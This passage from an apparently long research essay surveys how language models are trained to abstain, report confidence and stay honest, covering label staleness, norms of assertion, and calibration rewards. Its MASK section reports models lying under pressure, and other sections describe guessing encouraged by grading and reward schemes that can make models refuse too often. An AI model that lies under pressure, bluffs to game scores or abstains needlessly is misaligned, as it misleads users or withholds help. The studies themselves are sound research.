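RETAIN scored 58.6 on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of answerable questions it got right. The best comparison method scored 40.1. Retrieval alone scored 40.0. Adding the classifier raised this to 46.6, and fine-tuning the answering model raised it to 58.6. RETAIN also declined to answer 87.6 percent of a separate set of questions that people cannot answer either.

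The comparison is somewhat uneven because this method could consult passages, while the other methods had to answer from memory. The other methods' training set also contained 36,020 answerable questions and only 1,770 unanswerable ones, so they had few examples of when to abstain. Even so, a supporting passage distinguishes a recorded fact from a guess based on a surname better than a run of correct samples does. Preparing the passages for search took three GPUs 240 hours, and the method works only for developers who have the training data.

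### Training for the same answer in every wording

A developer can also try to change C itself, so that the model answers correctly however the question is worded. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases, the model answered more questions correctly in every wording but fewer in at least one wording. They trained it only on the SimpleQuestions dataset, but the same pattern appeared on another dataset, PopQA. The share of PopQA questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent, while the share answered correctly in at least one fell from 24.3 to 23 percent.

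The gains held for test paraphrases written by other models, so Qwen3-8B had not just adapted to one paraphraser's style. Its accuracy on individual paraphrases of SimpleQuestions also rose, from 21.2 to 26.4 percent. Yu and colleagues compared the model only with itself before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much ordinary paraphrases would have helped.

Xu and colleagues trained a model to answer consistently across contexts. They taught a Qwen2.5 model 100 facts it had initially got wrong, then froze a copy. They trained the original to give the same answers as the copy even when related or irrelevant text came before the question. It then answered 93 percent of the questions correctly in normal conditions and 60.6 percent under misleading pressure. The best other training method reached 33.4 percent under pressure. With only 100 facts, the exact figures are uncertain, but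 the difference is large. Xu and colleagues warn that the same technique could make false beliefs resist correction, which might happen if someone applied it to F.

Both methods reward the model for stable answers, whatever makes them stable. They could make question C pass the every-wording rule, but they wouldn't give the model better evidence than the surname in question B.

### Why labels go out of date

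Most labels describe the model before training. Fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling a fact it already has, so it may become able to answer a question labelled unknown. If the training set still pairs that question with "I don't know", the model learns to withhold the answer.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tested for this by briefly fine-tuning Llama3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then checking the other questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model's probability of choosing the right option rose for 69 percent of the questions where it had been below one half. On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce the answer itself, only about 12 percent of such questions improved after the same amount of training, and about 23 percent after eight times as much.

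These figures count any improvement, so they overstate how many labels would change. A question whose chance of a right answer rose from 20 to 21 percent would count as improved but remain unknown under most rules. The problem is real, but it seems much smaller for open questions than the MMLU result suggests.

Zhu and colleagues respond by removing questions on which the model improves during the trial run from those that teach abstention. Of the remaining questions, they keep the ones on which the model is least certain. They also want to avoid giving opposite labels to very similar questions. On MMLU, wrong answers fell from 21.6 percent with ordinary correctness labels to 9.6 percent with their method. Correct answers also fell, from 63.9 to 53.3 percent, and refusals rose from about 14 to 37 percent. The method still scored better on the measure they designed.

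Scores that depend on the old labels have the same weakness. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model starts with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. After one kind of training it has 30 right, 20 wrong and 50 refused, and after another it has 30 right, 15 wrong and 55 refused. The honesty score from *Alignment for Honesty* is slightly higher for the first trained model, at 0.80 against 0.79. The second refuses five more questions it used to get right, which lowers its score by 0.05, while its five new right answers raise the score by only about 0.044.

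A developer can keep labels current by making new ones throughout training. *REIN* (2026) draws 16 responses from the current version of the model and describes the resulting boundary between known and unknown questions as relative to that version and its sampling settings. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, also treat a question as answerable if any response in the current batch of samples is right. For an answerable question, a correct answer earns +1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If no response is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

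Training on this rule alone can make a model too cautious. Early on, many batches contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining looks best and the model may stop trying to answer. Gao and colleagues therefore add a first stage in which half the questions carry a reward for right answers and no penalty for anything else. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions that people had typed into Google:

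| Training method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that permits abstention | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuning on labels fixed in advance | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the same rewards for every question | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Updated labels alone | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Updated labels after the first stage | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

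The full method did best, but updated labels alone performed much like fixed rewards. Most of the gain in correct answers came from the first stage, so the results are only weak evidence that out-of-date labels were the main problem. Updating labels also doesn't correct a lenient definition of "known". Whenever one response to D is right, Gao and colleagues penalise an abstention as heavily as a wrong year, which teaches the model to guess.

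Another solution is to freeze the answering model and train a separate scorer. The scorer estimates the probability that an answer is right, and the system releases the answer only if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this approach with training a Qwen3-14B model to abstain. Training the scorer cannot change what the frozen model can answer, so the scorer's labels stay valid until the developer replaces the model or the facts change.

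## Whether honesty training should target knowledge, belief or confidence

If honesty means saying what one believes, a model that believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, and always tells users so, is answering honestly. But because the answer is false, every criterion in the comparison of six imaginary questions labels the question unknown, and training on that label teaches the model to say "I don't know".

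Truthfulness, by contrast, means saying what is true. The definition in *Alignment for Honesty* is closer to truthfulness than to honesty in this sense, because it never counts a wrong answer as honest, even a sincere one.

### What a speaker needs before making a claim

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about assertion, the act of stating something as true. Under the sincerity norm, people should assert only what they believe. Under the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996, they should assert only what they know. Someone who sincerely repeats the misconception about brains follows the sincerity norm but breaks the knowledge norm, since nobody can know a falsehood. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists other candidates, including rules that require truth, good grounds, or a rational belief that one knows, and proposes asking whether a machine-learning system could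 follow each one.

The best argument for the knowledge norm uses a lottery. Before the result is public, it seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket lost", even though you may believe it and are almost certainly right. The knowledge norm explains this because you don't know that the ticket lost. Williamson also points out that when people challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", they assume that the speaker claims to know it, and that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is."

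The case for the sincerity norm is that people can make honest mistakes. A teacher who learned the 10 percent figure from a trusted textbook and repeats it in class has not been dishonest, and could not have detected the error by checking their own mind. A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that the teacher broke the rule but is not to blame, like someone who takes the wrong coat from a rack by mistake. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that a person can break the knowledge norm without being dishonest.

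Some philosophers reject Williamson's arguments altogether. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, denies that knowledge is the norm of assertion, and *Assertion and Its Many Norms* holds that the state required of a speaker depends on the type of assertion and its purpose. On the second view, a quiz contestant and a pharmacist reading out a dose could be subject to different norms.

The two norms would fit together if people should also believe only what they know, a proposal discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. Sincere speakers assert only what they believe, so if they also followed this rule, they would assert only what they knew. Frank Hindriks tried to derive the knowledge norm of assertion in this way. Ball, in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, objects that the derivation confuses two senses of "must", but he suggests two possible repairs.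 Even if the derivation fails, training could be divided along similar lines, with one part improving the model's beliefs and another making its statements match them.

Language models seem to expect people to say what they believe, even when their evidence contradicts it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models situations involving a character called Robin. In one, Robin has evidence that a claim is true, such as engineering reports that a skywalk is safe, but believes it is false. The models rated how likely Robin was to make each of four statements. All but one model, with or without reasoning, allowed that Robin might assert that the claim was false. A norm requiring good evidence would forbid this, while the sincerity norm permits it. However, the ratings are about what a character would probably say, so they don't show which norm the models follow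 in their own answers.

Whether a model asserts anything is also debatable. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reports Butlin and Viebahn's view that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion, and that some models fine-tuned for correctness meet this condition. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that it may not matter whether a model's output counts as assertion. For example, passengers can learn a departure time from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement, as long as the right information reliably causes the words.

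### Whether an answer key can teach honesty

An answer key records what is true, not what the model believes. Suppose training rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones, and rewards abstentions on questions the model usually gets wrong:

| What the model believes | What it says | True? | Sincere? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use 10 percent of their brains | "10 percent" | No | Yes | Penalty |
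| People use 10 percent of their brains | "I don't know" | Yes | No | Reward |
| People use 10 percent of their brains | "Nearly all of it" | Yes | No | Reward |
| People use nearly all of their brains | "Nearly all of it" | Yes | Yes | Reward |

In the second row, the model doesn't know how much of the brain people use, so "I don't know" is true. But if it is convinced that the figure is 10 percent, that answer would hide its belief.

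Training could still make the model's "I don't know" sincere. If the model learns that popular claims about the brain are often wrong, it may come to doubt that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Or it may learn only to say "I don't know" when someone asks about brains, and still rely on the misconception when it plans a biology lesson. Both outcomes get the same reward under the answer key. This training can teach accuracy and caution, and may make the model more honest as a result, but the reward alone can't show whether it has.

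### Telling a lie from a mistake

To test for honesty separately, a researcher needs a measure of belief that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to be accepted as true.

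Their test has 1,500 examples. Each contains a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also ask about the claim neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. Another language model identifies the answer in each response. A program measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief inferred from its neutral answers, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer under pressure and in every neutral conversation would be honest but inaccurate.

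In early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Those models are now old, but the difference between the accuracy and honesty results is still informative. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A benchmark that scored only correct answers would have shown the larger models improving without showing the decline in honesty.

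Two checks give reasonable evidence that the test detects what it is meant to. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the test's verdicts 83.6 percent of the time. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic results 86.4 percent of the time.

The test is much less useful against bluffing. If a model names a different year each time someone asks when a bridge opened, it has no consistent belief, so no year it names can count as a lie. Ren and colleagues calculate the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, so a model with no consistent beliefs would score 100 percent. They report such cases separately, but a developer who trained only on the score would have no reason to discourage guesses.

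A developer worried about deception should therefore target belief. This could be done without an answer key by rewarding a model for saying under pressure what it says in neutral conversations, although a model could also earn that reward by repeating the same falsehood in both. A developer who wants people to rely on a model's factual answers needs something closer to the knowledge norm. Labels can't establish that a model knows a fact, but the developer can require that its answers be likely enough to be right.

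### When answering is worth the risk

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model how sure it must be before it answers. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to

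p > t

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The top row shows how most tests grade models. A guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which may help explain why models guess instead of abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times,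 telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that guessing starts in pretraining, so grading explains only part of it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they prove that, under simplified conditions, a pretrained model makes errors even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but ordinary grading discourages this.

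The 2026 paper also tests whether a stated penalty changes which method looks better. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy without check | With check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
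| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model. It lowered ordinary accuracy but improved scores under the stated penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They answered too often even though they had been given the rule.

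Under the formula, the threshold that researchers apply to sampled accuracy reflects how they weigh wrong answers against right ones, not where knowledge begins. If sampled accuracy is a good estimate of *p*, a threshold of 0.1 is right for someone who thinks a wrong answer is only a ninth as bad as a right answer is good, and a threshold of 0.9 is right for someone who thinks it is nine times as bad.

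### Whether higher stakes take knowledge away

The right value of *t* depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing a lift's capacity limit. A developer might choose 0.5 for a pub quiz and 0.95 for a medicine's dose.

High stakes do not always call for silence, though. *Norms of Assertion* notes that all sides in the debate accept that a speaker may break the norm when someone's life is at stake. A hiker with a snakebite, far from help, may need a model's best guess. If abstaining costs *a* points and a wrong answer costs *L*, answering pays when

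p > (L − a)/(1 + L)

With L = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if abstaining costs nothing, but only 0.5 if it costs four points.

Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows. In a case from Jason Stanley, Hannah wants to deposit a cheque and remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing important depends on the deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open this Saturday. If a closed bank would make her miss a crucial payment, many people are reluctant to say that she knows, although her evidence is the same. Stanley concludes that knowledge depends partly on practical interests, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a related view. They reason that a person who knows something can rely on it when deciding what to do. Hannah can't sensibly rely on the bank being open when so much is at stake, so she doesn't know that it will be.

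The main question is whether knowledge is always enough to act on. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* describes Mikkel Gerken's rule, which requires as much warrant as the situation calls for. That may be more or less than knowledge requires. Under this rule, Hannah could know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to check. The rule avoids the odd result that she loses knowledge when a bill arrives, but its defenders must explain why she seems not to know when she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes other views, in which the standard for assertion changes with context, so that some situations require knowledge and others only justified belief.

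Stanley's view is hard to apply to a language model, because it ties knowledge to the knower's practical situation, and a model may have nothing at stake. If the user's stakes count instead, the same model could know a medicine's maximum dose when a quiz player asks and not know it when a nurse asks, so no fixed "known" label could be right for both. On Gerken's view, the label could stay fixed while the model answered the quiz player and declined to answer the nurse. The developer could choose the same thresholds under either view, and so doesn't have to settle the dispute first.

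### Training a model to state its confidence

If the threshold varies from user to user, it makes sense to train a model to estimate *p* and leave the choice of *t* until later. Ni and colleagues do this in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict how many of its 20 samples will agree with its greedy answer. This requires no answer key and measures something like the strength of a belief. In the second, the model learns from a small set of questions to predict the share of samples that will be correct. For the question about brains, the model learns a confidence of 1 in the first stage and would learn 0 in the second if that question were included.

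The researchers left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained small added components, which give a confidence score before the model answers. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. Chance is 50 percent. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five question sets of the kinds used in training and five others:

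| Method | Questions with answer-key labels | Familiar sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Training on accuracy alone | 1,000 | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Training on agreement, then accuracy | 1,000 | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Training on accuracy alone | About 560,000 | 86.2% | 85.8% |

With the first stage, 1,000 labelled questions worked nearly as well as 560,000 without it. As a guide to correctness, agreement alone scored 90.2 percent on TriviaQA but only 55.4 percent on a set of multi-step questions, where the model must often have repeated its mistakes. After the second stage, the multi-step score was 82.1 percent.

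AUROC measures only how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8 would score 100 percent, even though its confidence in the wrong answers would be far too high. Calibration requires that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward calibration directly. Their model reasons, answers and then states a confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

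c − (q − c)²

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 100 percent confidence gives an average penalty of 0.30, while stating 70 percent gives 0.21, the lowest possible. Overstating and understating confidence therefore both reduce the expected reward. When the stated confidence *q* equals the chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that the method improves both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding correctness alone can make calibration worse.

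### Measuring restraint and calibration

A model that is good at abstaining can still misjudge how confident it should be. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measure both abilities in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. They define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification, which differs from both sincerity and truthfulness. Their 3,000 questions are about invented people and things, events after a model's training, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

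The combined score has three weighted parts. Restraint (0.30) is the share of responses that abstain or hedge. Avoidance of falsehood (0.45) is the share that are anything other than an unhedged wrong answer. Calibration (0.25) is calculated only for unhedged answers.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
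| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer most often, but its confidence in the answers it gave was less accurate than that of GPT-5.4 mini, which rarely declined. The models answered 99.2 percent of questions correctly when the researchers restored the missing values, so inability to read the documents doesn't explain the differences.

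The exact scores are less certain than they appear in the table. An automatic classifier labeled each response as an abstention, a hedge or an unhedged claim, and its labels agreed only modestly with those of human coders. In a sample of 560 responses, the classifier understated restraint by about 0.14 on average.

Stated confidence was also hard to interpret. The prompt instructed models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer, but they did so after 7 to 80 percent of abstentions, depending on the model. Some instead reported near-certainty, which may have referred to the decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore leave abstentions out of the calibration score.

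Their combined score would make a poor training target. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention scores 0.75 and a correct flat answer only 0.45, so a model would score highest by never giving a flat answer, even when certain. This matters little for questions about invented people, which have no right answer. But 23.6 percent of responses to the obscure questions were flat and correct, and each would have scored higher as an abstention. The rule that Kalai and colleagues propose avoids this problem, because a correct answer always scores higher than an abstention.

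### What changes when confidence comes in degrees

Graded confidence can separate some lucky guesses from knowledge when sampled accuracy can't. For example, the model guessed the birth years of 720 botanists and got 20 right. If a confidence predictor can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones, it minimizes squared error by giving all 720 the average accuracy, about 3 percent. The 20 lucky guesses then get low confidence despite their perfect sampled accuracy. Similarly, a predictor trained on many actors might give "French" 75 percent confidence when the model is guessing from a surname, even though the model gives that answer every time.

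This works only if the predictor learns what kinds of questions the model gets right. If it memorises the result for each botanist, it will assign 100 percent confidence to lucky guesses. The average also depends on which questions are in the training set, so choosing the data raises the generality problem again. A predictor trained mostly on famous scientists, whose birth years the model has learned, could be far too confident about obscure botanists.

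Degrees of confidence also help with the lottery. A model that can't properly say "Your ticket lost" can say "Your ticket almost certainly lost", which it may well know from the odds. Vollet (2020) defends a norm of assertion based on certainty that comes in degrees, which suits such hedged claims better than a rule that either permits or forbids each claim.

The model with the misconception about brains could also be both sincere and well calibrated. If it can't distinguish this claim from other widespread claims, 90 percent of which are true, it should answer "10 percent" and add that it is 90 percent sure. That answer reports its evidence honestly and gives the user some warning, but it is still false.

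Sampled accuracy has other faults that also affect the predictor. The grader's mistakes are part of its training data, and if the training questions are all phrased like an encyclopedia, it may be overconfident when a user words a question differently. It can also learn to be 100 percent confident of a claim that is true only by accident, like the confused music writer's.
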